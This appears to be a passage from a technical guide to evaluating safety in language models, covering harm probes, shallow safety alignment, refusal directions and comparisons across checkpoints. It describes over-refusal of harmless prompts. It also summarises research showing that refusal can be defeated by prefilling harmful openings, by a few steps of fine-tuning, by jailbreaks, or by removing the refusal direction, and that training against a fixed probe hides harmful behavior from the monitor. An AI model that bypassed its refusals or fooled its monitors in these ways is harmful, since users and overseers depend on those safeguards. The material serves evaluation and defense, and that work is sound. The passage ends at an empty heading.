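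Most probe studies use AUC, often called AUROC, to report how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold. If every score on a new dataset drops by the same amount, AUC does not change, but the probe may stop flagging anything. An evaluator should therefore report both AUC and accuracy.

### High scores that collapse on new data

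*False Sense of Security* shows that a probe with excellent scores can fail on harmful prompts from new datasets. The researchers took activations from the last token and last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and trained probes to separate a harmful dataset from a harmless one. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two unseen harmful datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, the probes flagged between 0% and 43% of the prompts. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% accuracy on the held-out prompts to 0.5% and 0.4% on the unseen datasets.

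The researchers then tested what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar datasets, and usually more than 95%. Next, GPT-4o made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts with alarming words.

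Activations from the first layer, where the model has done little processing, already gave 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data. The failures on unseen data were similar at the first, middle and last layers, and other types of classifier failed on the rewritten prompts too.

### What the collapse says about the model

The researchers' experiments do not support their conclusion that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". They varied the classifier, the layer and the model, but always trained on harmful and harmless prompts from different sources. Phrasing, topic and harm changed together in the training data, so training did not favor a probe that detects harm over one that detects phrasing or topic.

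A probe can fail even if the model represents harm perfectly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the activations contain one number for harm (+1 or −1) and one for phrasing (+3 for the style of the harmful dataset, −3 for the style of the harmless one). Every harmful training prompt is then (1, 3) and every harmless one is (−1, −3). The researchers' main classifier, a support vector machine, maximizes the margin between the classes, which here gives w = (0.1, 0.3) and a score of 1 for the harmful prompts. A harmless prompt in the harmful style, (−1, 3), scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the probe flags it almost as strongly. If the training data included all four combinations of harm and phrasing, the same method would give w = (1, 0), which puts no weight on phrasing.

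The paper contains evidence that the models could recognize harm. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100%, and the researchers concluded that the probes had failed to capture what the models understood. But they report this test only for ordinary datasets, where vocabulary alone largely separates safe prompts from harmful ones. Asking the models about the bread prompts would have been more informative.

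Better training data can make probes more robust, but a classifier that sees only the text may do about as well. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 open models on 2,248 prompts with misleading wording, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with a violent verb. They trained linear probes on 2,000 examples per class, including harmless requests that sound harmful and harmful ones that do not. The median AUC was 0.81, well above chance. A classifier trained on the same examples using general-purpose sentence embeddings, without access to the model's activations, reached 0.79 to 0.81, so the probes had found little that the text alone did not reveal.

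### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

Harm also tends to coincide with refusal, so a probe meant to detect harm may instead detect that the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token. Template tokens are the few fixed tokens that follow the user's text in a chat model and open the model's turn.

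At each position, they located the average refused harmful prompt and the average accepted harmless prompt, then checked which average was closer to the exceptions, which were accepted harmful prompts and refused harmless ones. Accepted harmful prompts were closer to the other harmful prompts at the last instruction token, but closer to the other accepted prompts at the last template token. Refused harmless prompts showed the reverse pattern. The instruction token thus seemed to encode whether the prompt was harmful, and the template token seemed to encode whether the model would refuse it.

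Each position gives one direction. The harmfulness direction runs from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones, and the refusal direction runs from the average on accepted prompts to the average on refused ones. Zhao and colleagues report that the two were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1, but adding either one to the activations could make the model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

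The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence, because a push toward refusal would not produce it. The unchanged "No" is ambiguous, because the refusal direction may not affect the model's judgment, or it may simply make words like "No" more likely. In reply to a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens directly. They also found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while much of the harmfulness signal remained, which suggests that a model can comply with a request that it internally represents as harmful.

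Later studies support the separation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found the two representations partially distinct in attacks spread over several messages, and *HARC* (2026) introduced a fine-tuning method that deliberately couples them. Mishra and colleagues tested the separation across models. For each pair of models A and B, they took the prompts that only one of the two refused. They calculated how well A's harm score picked out the prompts that A refused (an AUC, π_AB), did the same for B, and combined the results:

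Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If both scores measured only how harmful the text looked, they would rank the prompts identically. They would then predict B's refusals as badly as they predicted A's well, and Π would be zero. A positive Π means each score tracks its own model's decisions. The median Π was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. Using the model's probability of beginning its answer with a refusal as the score gave 0.45.

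The separation is less useful for catching harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard on the instruction-token representation and found it competitive with Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. On the reworded prompts, however, Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 beat Latent Guard in every model. So did a word-count classifier trained on a larger, more varied set, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with a median of 0.62 for Latent Guard. Mishra and colleagues also set each monitor's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the model's own refusals did. At that rate, the models' refusals caught 32% of the harmful prompts, Latent Guard caught 23%, and the same method applied at the template token caught 44%.

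The harm score from the template token mostly reflects what the model is about to do, so that last figure is less of a success than it looks. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 harmful prompts that this method had counted as answered, only 13 answers gave harmful help. Much of the probe's apparent advantage therefore came from detecting refusals that the phrase search missed. An evaluator who wants evidence beyond a checkpoint's behavior should probe the instruction token instead.

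### Probe accuracy that outlives behavior

A probe can still detect a distinction in a model's activations after the model stops acting on it. Nayan and colleagues asked models whether prompts came from testing or from deployment, then reworded the prompts. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, which is below chance. A probe trained on activations from the original prompts still had an AUC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of held-out prompts.

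This distinction concerns tests rather than harm, and the model had barely expressed it even before the rewording. The 0.98 may also be partly due to quirks of that question set. Probes trained on a different set of contrasting prompts and applied to the same questions reached an AUC of at most 0.86 in any model.

In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lay in the activations of 14 models, using 16 matched pairs such as prompts about building an explosive device and a birdhouse at home. Models with greater separation complied less with harmful requests, but the correlation was only −0.55, so separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. One model, fine-tuned to remove its restrictions, kept a separation of 5.45 standard deviations, so a probe would have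 made it look safe even though it complied with 97% of harmful requests.

Post-training can change how a model uses a distinction without much changing how well a probe reads it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions on two kinds of judgment. Probes could tell whether a human or an AI had written a German text, but the models' answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. On average, post-training made the answers worse by 0.34 standard deviations of separation between the two classes. Post-training helped when the models judged whether negated statements were true. Probes read the truth almost perfectly in every model, and post-training fixed the answers of several models that had not used it.

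In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correct authorship judgments about news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but inverted on chat messages, although probes on the text itself changed little. The inverted answers followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the original model. Even correct labels can teach a model to use a feature that predicts the wrong answer in a new setting.

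A probe can find information that seems missing from a model's behavior even when that information reaches the output. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of beginning with a refusal on each harmful prompt and a 1% chance on each harmless one. If an evaluator records only the most likely answer, the model appears never to refuse, yet its output probabilities separate the prompts perfectly. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, checked for this in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model that had to recall which task belonged to which name. On the final checkpoint's wrong answers, a classifier trained on the last activations had no detectable advantage over one trained on the model's scores for the possible answers. An evaluator should make the same comparison before concluding that information a model represents is missing from its output.

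### Training the probe and choosing baselines

Confounded training data can be fixed with the crossed design described earlier, using equal numbers of training prompts in all four cells for each suspected cue. All versions of a scenario should go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe can recognize the scenario. The test set should also include sources not used in training. In Mishra and colleagues' study, every activation monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts from familiar sources, so that test could not distinguish good monitors from poor ones. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists paraphrases and adversarial word swaps among the standard checks.

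The probe then needs baselines trained on the same examples, including a word-count classifier and a classifier based on sentence embeddings. If these baselines do as well as the probe, the probe's score does not show that the checkpoint represents more about harm than the wording reveals.

An untrained copy of the network is another useful baseline, because probes can extract significant information even from random features (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). In an exploratory report, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tracked a simple harm direction through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Its AUC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. The model's learning was visible only on test prompts that a language model had rewritten with different vocabulary, where the AUC was between 0.6 and 0.8 early on and rose gradually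 as training progressed.

### Shuffled labels

Even a linear probe can fit accidental patterns when activations have thousands of dimensions. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with control tasks. In their language experiments, each type of word received a random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorizing them. They defined

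selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Probes trained on two sets of activations could have nearly equal accuracy but very different selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create an unnatural task that is best solved by pure memorization.

A more practical problem with safety data is that a probe gets high selectivity even if it detects only a cue correlated with harm, because random labels break the link between harm and every cue at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. Suppose 90% of the prompts from one source are harmful and 10% of the prompts from another, equally large source are. A probe that detects only the source has an AUC of 0.90. If the evaluator shuffles all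 the labels, the control's AUC falls to about 0.50, and the gap of about 0.40 counts as high selectivity.

Shuffling labels only within each source solves this, because each source keeps its share of harmful prompts. A control probe can then still reach 0.90 by recognizing the source, and the gap disappears. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control for a different cue, a hidden state's position in the reasoning. Its probes beat controls shuffled within each position by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they were detecting more than position. An evaluator can do the same for any cue found in the training data.

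One shuffled run is not enough. Maruyama and Pace did 20 and got an average AUC of 0.51, but single runs at later checkpoints could score far above or below that by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles for each of three versions of a model.

### Reusing or refitting a probe across checkpoints

An evaluator with several checkpoints can train a probe on one and reuse it on the others, or fit a new probe to each. A reused probe can lose accuracy even when a different direction still separates the prompts, and a refitted probe can find that direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the two during RL on coding tasks, using the same kind of recall test as before. The reused probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probe's fell only to 0.792. Anyone relying on the reused probe alone would have overestimated how much information became unreadable. The difference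 between the two falls does not precisely measure how far the representation moved, because a probe's fit can worsen for other reasons.

How well a direction transfers also depends on when in training it was found. Maruyama and Pace's directions from about the first 10,000 steps worked during pretraining but degraded considerably after post-training, whereas those from about step 80,000 onward worked at both stages.

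A probe refitted at each checkpoint can improve for reasons unrelated to safety training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tracked the error of a probe trained on OLMo 3 7B to classify statements as true or false. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released pretrained model, and post-training lowered it further. An evaluator should use the same number of labels at every checkpoint and fit a second probe for a distinction unrelated to safety. If both probes improve equally, the model's representations may have become easier to read in general.

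A probe is worthless as a test of a model that developers trained against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training that pushed a model's activations toward the side a probe classified as harmless. With a fixed probe, the activations crossed the boundary but the harmful behavior remained. Harmful behavior fell substantially when the researchers kept updating the probe during training, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmful content.

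### Combining probe results with behavior

The table below assumes a harm probe trained on crossed data, read at the last instruction token and tested on unseen sources.

| Probe result | Behavior on crossed tests | Most likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats text classifiers | Follows harm | The checkpoint represents harm and may act on it | Test causal use |
| Beats text classifiers | Follows the cue | Harm is readable, but refusal depends on something else | Check the refusal probabilities, then test causal use |
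| Only matches text classifiers | Follows harm | The behavior is the better evidence, and the probe adds little | Try other layers and harder prompts |
| Only matches text classifiers | Follows the cue | This fits a shallow model, but the probe may have missed a representation of harm | Try other layers, and ask the model directly about harm |
| High on familiar sources, poor on crossed tests | Either | The probe learned a cue | Fix the training data |
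| Reused probe fails, refitted probe works | Unchanged | The representation moved | Replace the old probe |
| Same at both checkpoints | Worse at the later one | Training changed how the model uses the distinction | Compare refusal probabilities |

To test causal use, an evaluator changes the activations along the probe's direction and checks whether the behavior changes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) did this for refusal. Removing one direction largely eliminated refusals, and adding it caused refusals of harmless requests. A harm direction needs the same test, with random directions of equal size for comparison. If removing it changes nothing, the model may still be using harm information stored in other directions, so the evaluator should refit the probe after the removal and check whether harm is still readable.

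Many open checkpoints will probably fall in the rows where the probe only matches text classifiers, as the 15 models did on average in Mishra and colleagues' study. A text classifier trained on thousands of labeled prompts learns a good deal about which requests are harmful, so a model whose probe only matches it may still represent harm. The most useful prompts for testing a probe are those where text classifiers fail. On harmful requests with a persuasive justification, the study's linear probes beat the comparable sentence-embedding classifier by 0.11 AUC, with a clear advantage in all 15 models.

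## Testing how deep and how concentrated the refusal mechanism is

A checkpoint can represent harm, refuse every harmful prompt in a test, and still have a refusal mechanism that breaks easily. Xie, Zhang and colleagues say in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that the effect of current safety training doesn't extend far enough into the answer, and that the refusal mechanism it produces is fragile. An evaluator with access to the weights can measure the first weakness by comparing the trained model with its base model (the same model before post-training) at each position in an answer. The evaluator can measure the second by estimating how many independent directions in the activations carry the refusal.

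### How far into the answer training reaches

At each position in an answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The KL divergence measures how much two models' probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. For a prompt x and an answer y, the divergence at position k is

D(k) = Σ π_trained(v | x, y before k) ln [π_trained(v | x, y before k) / π_base(v | x, y before k)],

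summed over all tokens v. The evaluator averages D(k) over many prompts and plots it against k.

As an invented example, suppose the two models differ only in how likely they are to refuse, and training has changed that likelihood much more at the first word than later on. At the first word, the trained model has a 95% chance of refusing and the base model a 5% chance, which gives a divergence of 2.65 nats. Twenty words into a harmful answer, the trained model has a 3% chance of breaking off and the base model a 1% chance, which gives 0.01 nats.

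In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B diverged from their base models much more in the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. They called this shallow safety alignment. They measured it on 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers written by another model. The chat models' refusals were also formulaic. On harmful instructions, Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

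A shallow profile suggests that once an answer gets past its opening without a refusal, little in the model will stop it from continuing. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first few tokens most, and a few steps of it raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Both models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but an evaluator can take the same measurement on any checkpoint whose base model is available.

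### Why training stops at the first words

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the examples a model is trained on. In SFT, the example refusals refuse from the first words, because people don't naturally write an answer that starts helping with a crime and then stops. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there are few harmful continuations for the reward to penalize.

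The loss function also concentrates most of the training signal on the first word of a refusal. Training minimizes −ln p for each token in the refusal, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and the gradient on the token's score (its logit) has size 1 − p. If the base model gives the opening word a probability of 5%, that word has a loss of 3.0 and a gradient of 0.95. The words after "I cannot" are easy to predict, and a word with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.1.

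Base models seem able to finish a refusal that has been started for them. When Qi and colleagues began the response with one of five refusal openings, the Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, and the Gemma base model's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that the concentration comes from training on sequences in general. Early positions influence everything after them, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late position contributes only to its own term. They measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the answer and 0.5 later in Llama 3.1 8B.

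They also counted "base-favored tokens", which the base model considers more probable than the trained model does, and found more in harmful contexts than in harmless ones (about 45 versus 30 early in the answer, and 35 versus 25 later). They interpret these tokens as a sign of unfinished safety training. The count is weak evidence for that, because whenever two models' probabilities differ, each model must favor some tokens. Also, the most frequent base-favored tokens were punctuation and formatting, and the comparison paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model. An intervention provides better evidence. Lowering the scores of base-favored tokens as the model wrote reduced harmful continuations of a supplied opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most general benchmarks.

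Whatever the cause, developers can change how deep refusal goes. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which increased the divergence at later positions and made the model more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared how strongly standard DPO and preference training in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Staged training produced about three times as much suppression in total, and averaged 9.0 at positions 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

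### How much of alignment is restyling

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of a chat model's behavior they could reproduce by changing word choice alone. They trained Llama 2 base models to imitate the corresponding chat models, changing only the final layer, which converts the last activations into a score for each token. The earlier layers stayed the same, so the modified model processed its input exactly as the base model did.

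On AdvBench, a set of harmful questions, the rate of harmful answers fell from 66% to zero for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to zero for the 13-billion-parameter model, matching the chat models. The same change recovered, on average, 58% of the chat models' improvement in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. The modified models' probabilities nearly matched the chat models' for about the first ten tokens, but a gap remained later in the answer.

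AdvBench has no harmless questions, so a model that refused anything faintly alarming would also score zero. The modified models still answered school mathematics problems, so they didn't refuse everything, but those problems look nothing like harmful requests. The experiment does establish that the base models' final activations already separated the two kinds of question well enough for a single layer to act on the difference.

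A model with a shallow profile may still recognize harm later in its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally open the model's turn partway through harmful answers and read the activations there. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly those activations indicated that it was harmful. The activations of the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal.

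### Selective refusal in a base model

If base models already distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones, safety training may partly select an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this on the base version of Olmo 3 7B by fixing the first tokens of its answers to XSTest prompts and letting it write the rest.

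| Opening supplied | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 50.8 points |
| Paragraph break, then "Okay" | 81.9% | 4.2% | 77.7 points |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 10.3 points |

The harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest both contain alarming words, so those words alone cannot explain why the base model refused the harmful prompts ten times as often. When its output began with "Okay", the model tended to reason about the request before responding, and it became more selective about what it refused. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data.

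The apology made the model refuse almost everything, so the base models that looked safe after a refusal opening in the earlier experiment by Qi and colleagues might have refused harmless requests too. Their benchmark contained only harmful instructions and could not have detected this. A model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when it chooses its opening, which is the step that safety training changes most. Because the model computes its first word from the whole prompt, training that changes only that word can still change how the model makes this distinction.

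The best evidence that training can work by selection comes from mathematics. Starting the response with "Okay" raised the Olmo base model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. RL had raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The RL model diverged most from the base model in the first two positions and only slightly after that. To test whether the opening works through learned association, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training dataset and retrained the model. When its response started with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data.

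The evidence on refusal is weaker. The researchers did not edit refusals in the training data and retrain. In two Qwen3 base models, the "Okay" opening reduced refusals of harmful prompts, so the selective effect may be specific to Olmo. Even in Olmo, changing only the punctuation and whitespace before "Okay" shifted the refusal rate on harmful prompts by more than 40 percentage points. Olmo's base model had also seen refusals in its pretraining and mid-training data, which contain phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". If post-training selected a refusal mechanism, this earlier data had probably helped build it.

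An evaluator can find out how much post-training added by running the base model, with several openings, through the same crossed tests as the trained checkpoint. If, for example, the base model reaches a harm effect of 75 points with its best opening and the trained checkpoint reaches 80, then post-training mostly made the useful opening more likely, and further training could make it less likely again.

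### The refusal direction and its stable rank

The refusal direction describes where refusal sits inside the model. It is the difference between two averages,

ρ = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts),

at one layer, usually at the position where the model is about to write its first word. Zhao and colleagues grouped prompts by whether the model refused them, which gives much the same direction when the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones. As *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* showed, removing this direction largely eliminates refusals. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that vectors that steer a model toward or away from refusal kept most of their effect when the researchers removed 90% to 99% of their dimensions.

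An average cannot show whether individual prompts all produce the same shift. To find out, the evaluator subtracts the mean harmless activation from the activation on each harmful prompt and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix M. The stable rank of M is

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)/σ₁²,

where the σ are the singular values of M in descending order. The numerator is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and σ₁² is the part of that sum that lies along the strongest single direction. The stable rank is therefore 1 divided by the strongest direction's share of the total. If every harmful prompt shifts the activations in the same direction, the stable rank is 1. If the shifts are spread equally over ten perpendicular directions, it is 10.

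### From repeated openings to a concentrated mechanism

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, connects the stable rank to how training refusals begin. Take N training refusals and build a matrix E with one row for each refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros everywhere else. The stable rank follows in three steps:

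1. Every row contains exactly one 1, so the sum of the squared entries is N.
2. In the matrix EᵀE, the entry for two tokens counts the refusals that begin with both. No refusal begins with two different tokens, so every entry off the diagonal is zero, and each diagonal entry is the number of refusals that begin with that token.
3. The squared singular values of E are the eigenvalues of EᵀE, which are its diagonal entries. The largest is c_max, the count for the commonest first token.

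So sr(E) = N/c_max = 1/f_max, where f_max is the commonest token's share of the refusals.

If 800 of 1,000 refusals begin with "I'm sorry" and none of the others starts with the same token, the stable rank is 1/0.8 = 1.25, however varied the other 200 are. If a dataset has ten equally common openings with different first tokens, each has a share of 0.1 and the stable rank is 10. The formula depends only on the first token, and "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I am unable" typically start with the token "I", so a dataset with only those three openings would have a stable rank of 1.

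The result is exact for the training targets but only a prediction about the model. The gradient of the first-token loss with respect to the final activations is

g = W(p − e) = Wp − w,

where W is the matrix that converts activations into token scores, p is the model's current probabilities, e is the row of E written as a column, and w is the column of W for the correct token. All refusals that begin with the same token share the same w, so training pulls their activations in a common direction unless Wp cancels the effect. Stock refusals, which can also teach a model to react to single words, may therefore make the refusal mechanism more concentrated. But p, W and the earlier layers can all distort the relationship.

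### How far a small model follows the prediction

Labunets tested the prediction on OLMo 2 1B Instruct. The first experiment kept the weights fixed and calculated the gradients for 80 harmful prompts paired with refusals, varying the number of different first tokens across the refusals from one to 16. The gradients' stable rank generally rose with that number. It soon leveled off in the last layer, but was about twice as high at layer 7, in the middle of the network. The stable rank at layer 7 ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 times that of the targets, so the formula predicted the trend much better than the value.

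The model's own refusal activations had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 on each of seven sets of harmful prompts. The answers in its safety dataset began in many more ways than its own refusals did. Training on varied refusals therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will vary its own refusals or spread the refusal mechanism widely.

In the second experiment, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens in the refusals. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions, so their refusal rates were similar before the refusal direction was removed. Copies trained with more first tokens had activations with a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals after the removal. Over the training runs, the largest drop in refusal rate was 55 percentage points with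 eight first tokens and 37.5 with 16.

The model's released checkpoints had largely the same stable rank, but removing the refusal direction eliminated far fewer refusals in the checkpoint after SFT than in the checkpoints after DPO and RL. To measure how fragile refusal is, an evaluator should therefore remove the direction and count the remaining refusals. These experiments used one small model and few prompts, and they tested the directions on the same prompts used to estimate them, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models.

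### Three training methods compared

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares the refusal mechanisms that different post-training methods produce. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained three base models with each of three methods. The methods were plain SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Each cell below gives the rate of harmful responses to 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, then the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts.

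| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5%, 6.0% | 59.1%, 0.4% | 51.2%, 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8%, 59.6% | 44.2%, 36.0% | 35.3%, 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3%, 42.8% | 38.6%, 0.8% | 36.6%, 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8%, 34.4% | 3.4%, 31.6% | 18.8%, 32.0% |

ORPO prevented the largest number of harmful responses, and adding reasoning to SFT lowered over-refusal in all three models. Because ORPO needs paired answers, it used a different training set of 11,179 prompts, and the data may explain part of its advantage.

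The researchers examined concentration with activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activations of one layer or component with those from a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved from refusal toward compliance. An effect of 1 means the replacement switches the preference completely, 0 means it changes nothing, and a negative value means the component works against refusal. They did not measure per-position divergence or stable rank.

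In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the size of the direction relative to the activations peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO. After SFT with reasoning, it rose gradually across the network, so by this measure reasoning spreads refusal across more layers.

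The results for individual components differ. In Llama, one block in the last layer had an effect of 0.90 after SFT with reasoning, whereas ORPO produced smaller effects spread over several blocks. In Gemma, every patched component had an effect between 0.24 and 0.47 after SFT and ORPO, while SFT with reasoning left a few late blocks with strong effects in opposite directions. So the same training can make refusal look spread out across layers but concentrated in components. An evaluator who claims that refusal is concentrated should say whether they mean in layers or in components.

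*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* places models on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusal and attributes a model's position to its post-training recipe instead of its architecture. The differences between Llama, Gemma and Qwen under the same recipes suggest that the starting model matters too. The component results are also somewhat noisy. On 18 of 256 harmless prompts, the same checkpoint of the Gemma model trained with ORPO refused in one run and complied in another.

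Model size can also distort the results of this kind of test. *How Alignment Routes* found a similar refusal circuit in twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A small attention component reads what earlier layers have detected in the prompt and triggers later components that strengthen the signal to refuse. In smaller models, the trigger is a single attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), while in larger ones it is a band of heads across neighboring layers. Disabling heads one at a time had an effect up to 58 times weaker in the 72-billion-parameter models. An evaluator who tested only single heads could wrongly conclude that a large model has no localized refusal mechanism, because the mechanism spans several heads.

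### A fragile mechanism can still track harm

Depth and concentration measure how easily refusal breaks, not what triggers it. A model could judge harm perfectly but store the verdict as one number and open every refusal with "I cannot". Its safety training would look shallow, and its refusal activations could have a stable rank near 1. Another model might refuse any prompt containing one of ten phrases, with a different activation direction and refusal opening for each. If the phrases were equally common, its stable rank could be near 10, but it would still refuse a harmless request that contained one of them.

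Labunets's chemistry experiment is a real case of the second kind. The questions were harmless, so the copies learned to refuse ordinary requests, and the copy trained with 16 openings best retained this mistaken behavior. Among the Gemma models, those with evenly spread effects refused about a third of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the one with the uneven mechanism refused 0.8%. The uneven model also gave far more harmful responses than the ORPO version, so the structure of the mechanism does not predict which model is safer overall.

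Training for other purposes can also produce a shallow profile. The RL model that learned mathematics differed from its base model mainly in the first two positions, and its accuracy rose by more than 30 points. An evaluator should therefore calculate the divergence along harmless answers as well as harmful ones. If both profiles fall equally fast, the pattern may reflect a general change in how the model starts its answers.

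Fragility matters even when a refusal mechanism tracks harm, because later fine-tuning or anyone who can change the weights or activations can disable it. The behavioral tests should come first, since they show what refusal responds to in the intact model. The evaluator can then repeat the crossed test while weakening the refusal direction in small steps, with random directions of the same size as a control. If the model stops refusing harmful prompts without the cue well before it stops refusing harmless prompts with it, refusal depends more on the cue than on harm, even if the intact checkpoint passed the crossed test. The evaluator should also test general ability at each step, because steering along the refusal direction can damage the whole model. In the Llama model trained by SFT, strong steering reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 35.5% to zero.

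## Comparing checkpoints across a training run

A test of a single checkpoint shows how that model behaves, but not which stage of training produced the behavior. An evaluator can run the same tests on a series of checkpoints to see where a behavior changed and whether a later stage undid the change. Such comparisons showed, for example, that OLMo 3 mentioned tests more often as RL went on and that o3's grader gap grew.

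### Tracking cue and harm separately

In this invented series, a developer runs the same crossed test after each stage of post-training:

| | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful, cue present | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Refuses harmful, cue absent | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| Refuses harmless, cue present | 46% | 16% | 40% |
| Refuses harmless, cue absent | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Correct on an ordinary benchmark | 96% | 97% | 96.5% |
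| Cue effect | 44 points | 15 points | 44 points |
| Harm effect | 48 points | 79 points | 49 points |

The ordinary benchmark covers only the first and last of the four groups of prompts, so its score hardly changes. The crossed test shows that DPO made refusal depend much more on harm, and that RL reversed nearly all of that change.

The two effects can also rise together. For example, a model that refused nothing may learn to refuse only harmful prompts that contain the cue, so its refusals depend on the cue as much as on the harm.

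### Safety across OLMo 3's stages

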